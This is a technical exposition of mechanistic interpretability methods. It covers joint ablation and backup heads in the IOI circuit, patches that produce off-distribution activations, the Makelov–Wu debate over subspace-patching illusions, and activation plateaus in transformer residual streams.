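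Noising and denoising can agree on a component's effect even when the component interacts strongly with particular other components. For backup head 11.2 in the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction of only +0.002, so the two directions give almost the same result, but the head's cross term with the name movers is +0.60. The single-component interaction measures how the head interacts with the rest of the model as a whole, so opposite interactions with different parts of the model can cancel.

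A more direct check is to ablate the chosen components together and compare the drop in performance with the sum of the drops from ablating each one alone. This takes one extra run per prompt. If the gap is large, the individual scores aren't enough to characterize the set. A small gap is encouraging, but positive and negative cross terms can cancel here too, so the check is worth repeating on a few subsets.

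A study that uses low scores to rule components out needs to search over groups of components. If removing a head has little effect, that is evidence that the model can do without that head, but not that it can do without all such heads at once. Claims that a circuit is complete also need this search, because leaving out a backup component doesn't affect performance until the components it backs up are removed.

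Testing every combination of components is infeasible, but testing combinations of roles can take little compute. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 67 million sets, while its seven roles form 127. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by removing a whole role at once. This approach requires knowing the roles first, and grouping heads can hide differences among them, as it does with the backups. Where the roles are unknown, one can remove the highest-scoring components and score the rest again. That takes about as many runs as the original ranking, but it finds backups only for the components removed.

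## Interventions that put the model in states it never reaches

Removing components in groups can reveal backups, but the more outputs a researcher replaces, the less the model's internal state may resemble anything that real text produces. Training adjusted the later layers only for states that occurred in training, so they may behave abnormally in other states. The metric may then drop because of this disruption rather than because the component's contribution is missing. This objection applies to every ablation and patching score. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines when such states arise and when they matter.

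### Mixing two natural states

Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. A patch that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r). This point is r√2 ≈ 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc, even though each of its coordinates came from a natural state.

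Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape the set of natural states might have, mixing coordinates from different natural states can produce a state outside the set. Mixing is certain to stay inside the set only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property.

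The proof concerns single coordinates, but the same reasoning applies if we treat a component's whole output as the first coordinate and everything that bypasses the component as the second. Patching might combine a name mover's output for "Alice" with a residual stream from a sentence about Mary and John. Each occurs naturally, but the two may never occur together. The proof doesn't establish how far such a state is from natural ones, or whether the difference affects the result.

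Grant and colleagues measured the distance for three kinds of intervention:

- Mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between a model's average activations in two conditions. They tested it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- Sparse autoencoders, where the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original vector. They tested this in one layer of the same model.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace, a set of directions in the activations, and copies only that part from one run into another. They tested it in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model.

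Grant and colleagues mainly measured the earth mover's distance, which is how far the altered vectors would have to move, on average, to match a set of natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural vectors. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid. None of the three replaces the whole output of a head or MLP, so the results don't show how unnatural ordinary ablation is.

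### Harmless and harmful divergence

Changing an activation h to a value h + v that the model never produces is harmless if the output of all later layers stays the same. The simplest case is a change v that the next weight matrix W maps to zero, because then W(h + v) = Wh. Checking a single matrix isn't always enough. For example, the confidence neurons in GPT-2 small write to directions that the unembedding maps nearly to zero, but they still affect the output through LayerNorm's divisor.

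A departure is harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network chooses class A if the three outputs sum to more than zero and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The researcher adds the difference between the class averages to each B state to see whether the network's choice changes from B to A.

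| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds both times, but in the first B state it works only through unit 3, which is never active in a natural state. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the patch had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising A.

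Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the patched state back onto the nearest mixture of natural A states. In the example, this removes the activity in unit 3, and the network no longer chooses A. But the projection also undoes the patch on the second B state, which had worked through a normal unit. Both projections land on the average of the two A states, which the network assigns to class B. An average of natural states can therefore be unnatural, which is also a risk of mean ablation.

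A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the network has a third class, C, which it chooses when a context value exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 1.25 in normal runs but 0.75 after the patch on the first B state, so tests with low context values would not reveal the change. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts, though testing every context is impossible.

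An intervention that puts the model in states it never reaches can still show that a direction can control the output, because that claim doesn't depend on which hidden units carry the effect. The same intervention can mislead when the claim is about how the model normally produces the output, since the effect may then run through hidden units that the model doesn't normally use for it.

### Training interventions to stay natural

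For learned subspaces, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × (½ squared distance − ½ cosine similarity)

The distance and the similarity compare the patched vector with a target, the average of natural vectors that have the values the patch is meant to produce. In the Llama-based model, a small ε brought the patched vectors closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate.

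They also tested the penalty on artificial data with ten classes, applying it only to the directions that carry the relevant variables. The earth mover's distance along those directions fell from 0.032 with the ordinary DAS loss to 0.007 with the penalty alone, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The subspaces trained with the penalty also worked better on classes not used in training.

A smaller distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active, and the penalty reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones. Using the penalty requires knowing which natural states share the intended values, and its target is again an average. It also can't be applied to replacing a head's output with zeros or with its output on another prompt, because these interventions have no learned subspace to adjust.

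A detector would be more widely useful, and Nadaf includes one in *reward-lens*. It flags a patched output whose Mahalanobis distance from the component's normal outputs is greater than 2. This distance accounts for how much the normal outputs vary in each direction. The detector labels a flagged output harmful if the patch moves the score by at least 10% of the original difference between the two replies, and harmless otherwise.

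The threshold looks far too low. If a component's outputs contain 4,096 numbers and follow a normal distribution, a typical natural output is about √4,096 = 64 from the mean by this measure, so the detector would flag nearly everything. The labels would then depend only on effect size, so every important component would appear to have a harmful patch.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that a patch along one direction can succeed even if the model never uses that direction. For the patch to work, the activation along the direction must differ between the two prompts, and changing it must affect the output. A direction can have both properties if it is the sum of two unrelated parts, a disconnected part that differs between the prompts but never affects the output and a dormant part that could affect the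 output but is the same on both prompts. Patching along the sum writes the difference from the disconnected part into the dormant part.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the output for x = 5 by setting the second number to 2, although that number is zero on every real input, so it only seems to have found where the network stores its input.

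Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI, using pairs of prompts where the two names swap places. They used DAS to learn one direction that carries the names' positions in the hidden values of the layer 8 MLP, and another in the residual stream after that layer. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. At each position it has 3,072 hidden values but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. In the residual stream, they treated directions that don't affect the name movers' queries as disconnected.

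| Patch at the final position | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but leaves most of the residual stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider only the residual stream direction faithful. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such directions can exist even if the MLP has learned nothing about names.

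### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Natural activations usually vary along some directions that later weights ignore, so a real representation can also have a disconnected part. They regard effects like these as facts about how networks represent information, which would be evidence of hidden causal structure if confirmed.

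Their main counterexample is the direction of the third number in the copying network, which carries the signal. When they remove the disconnected part of this direction and patch along what remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the faithful direction.

This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues patch the line that the vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length 1. The output is then 5, and the faithful direction passes. But the illusory direction passes too, because this network has only one output and the remaining vector lies on the same line for every direction that affects it. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

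Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. In one experiment, the intervention reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this criticism. Several components usually share a signal, so one that reduces the logit difference by almost half matters even if it can't flip the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

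The comparison with the whole MLP is harder to dismiss. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if the response is approximately linear, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. So if patching one direction in the MLP gives 46.7% and patching the whole MLP gives −8%, patching the other directions together must give about −55%, and the first direction looks important only because the patch leaves the others out.

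Tanyel and Ayvaz compared copying a learned direction with copying the whole state at thousands of combinations of layer and sentence region in the residual streams of several language models. Copying the whole state had no significant positive effect at 4,630 of these combinations, but copying the learned direction did at 4,300 of those 4,630. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. The training objective explains much of the learned direction's larger effect, because it rewards directions that move the output further.

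A larger effect from patching one direction than from patching the whole activation doesn't prove an illusion, though. Patching the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison shows how much of an effect the network itself produces at a site, but leaves open whether to call the rest an illusion.

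### Does this affect whole heads and MLPs?

The illusion can occur only when a patch changes one part of a component's activation and leaves the rest. Replacing the whole output can't separate the parts, and on IOI it correctly showed that the layer 8 MLP does little to carry the names' positions. But if an MLP really contained two useful signals that cancelled out, a whole-component patch would miss both. Makelov and colleagues admit this possibility but find it unlikely, partly because effective directions also appear in random weights.

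The same problem can arise between components. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a network makes a decision from the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

where h₁ and h₂ are equal in every natural state, so they always cancel. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The patch reproduces the second state's answer, although the network normally decides by h₃ and h₄. If h₁ and h₂ were the outputs of two heads, patching one head would give this misleading result.

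Grant and colleagues doubt that exact cancellation is common in real models, but partial cancellation does occur, for example between name mover heads and negative name mover heads. Patching the members of such a pair both separately and together would show whether the effect depends on breaking the balance between them.

### Activation plateaus

How much an unnatural state matters also depends on how the model's output changes as activations move away from their original values. Small changes to the residual stream often have little effect on the output, while larger ones shift it sharply. Researchers call the region where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

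*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's after the first layer and recorded the output. The output typically stayed nearly constant on either side of a single sharp boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of MLP neurons switched on or off along the way. Models with random weights had no such stable regions. The boundaries appeared during training and sharpened as it continued, and they were sharper in larger models.

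The MLPs seem to produce the plateaus. In *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, holding the MLPs' outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely, but plateaus could still form when the attention outputs were held fixed. Plateaus also appeared in a model without LayerNorm.

One theory is that plateaus correct errors. If a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions, the features interfere slightly with each other, and later layers need to ignore this interference while still responding to real features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in six models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. The experiments rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the late residual stream had changed by a set amount.

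Directions for concepts such as gender or wealth broke the plateau sooner than mixtures of two such directions did. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim summarise this with an exponent p in

(a₁)ᵖ + (a₂)ᵖ = 1

where a₁ and a₂ are the changes along the two directions, each divided by the change that breaks the plateau alone. If only the overall size of the change mattered, p would be 2. It was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for concept directions. The difference is modest, since with p = 2.3 an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone. Individual directions differed far more, by a factor of up to about 70 in how strongly they affected the model's predictions.

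On a plateau, a gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of a patch, as it does when attention is saturated. Averaging gradients along the path from the original activation to the patched one helps if some of the points fall near the plateau's boundary.

Scaling a component's output by a large multiplier can push the residual stream across a boundary that the component's normal output never crosses. A small multiplier may leave the residual stream on the same plateau and have no visible effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding that removing a sparse autoencoder feature affected a model much more than doubling the feature's activation.

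The plateau experiments changed the whole residual stream at one position, not the output of one head. A head usually writes a small part of the stream, so removing one head may leave the model on the plateau, while removing several together may move it off. This could explain some cases where joint ablation does more damage than expected from the separate ablations, but these experiments don't test it.

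### How far does each kind of replacement go?

We can judge how unnatural a replacement is by how far it lies from what the component would have output on the same prompt, or by whether the component ever produces such an output. Let μ be the component's average output and V the average squared distance between its output and μ.

| Replacement | Average squared distance from the normal output | Does the component produce it naturally? |
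|---|---|---|
| Zero | ‖μ‖² + V | Usually not |
| Mean | V | Not necessarily |
| Resample | 2V | Yes |
| Output from a paired prompt | Depends on the pair, often small if the prompts are similar | Yes |

Zero ablation therefore moves the output further than resampling only if ‖μ‖² is greater than V, which is more likely in GPT-2 than in models whose average activations are close to zero.

These distances describe one component's output, not the state of the whole model afterwards. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* says that zeros and random noise can take a model far from its normal states, while averages and resampled outputs keep it closer, but it doesn't measure this for whole heads. The best evidence about noise is indirect. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiment, noise disrupted the name movers' attention, while replacing a name did not.

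How far an intervention moves an activation is also a poor guide to how much it harms the model's predictions. An earlier study found that errors made by sparse autoencoders changed GPT-2's predictions more than random changes of the same length did, so the errors seemed unusually harmful. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the comparison with a more realistic baseline direction, and the errors' effect was no longer unusually large. Natural replacements can also do more harm than unnatural ones. Activations from other text did so in Pochinkov and colleagues' test on Mistral 7B, though much of that text was random.

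Random controls like Huang's help detect general disruption. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, setting the units that seemed most important for grammar to average values lowered accuracy by an average of 7.88%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%. Almost three quarters of the drop could therefore come from general disruption.

Testing the model on unrelated tasks gives a second check. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing the five heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs most for school mathematics barely affected performance on general tasks, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros or averages. If zeroing these heads had simply put the model in a state it couldn't handle, performance on general tasks should have dropped much more.
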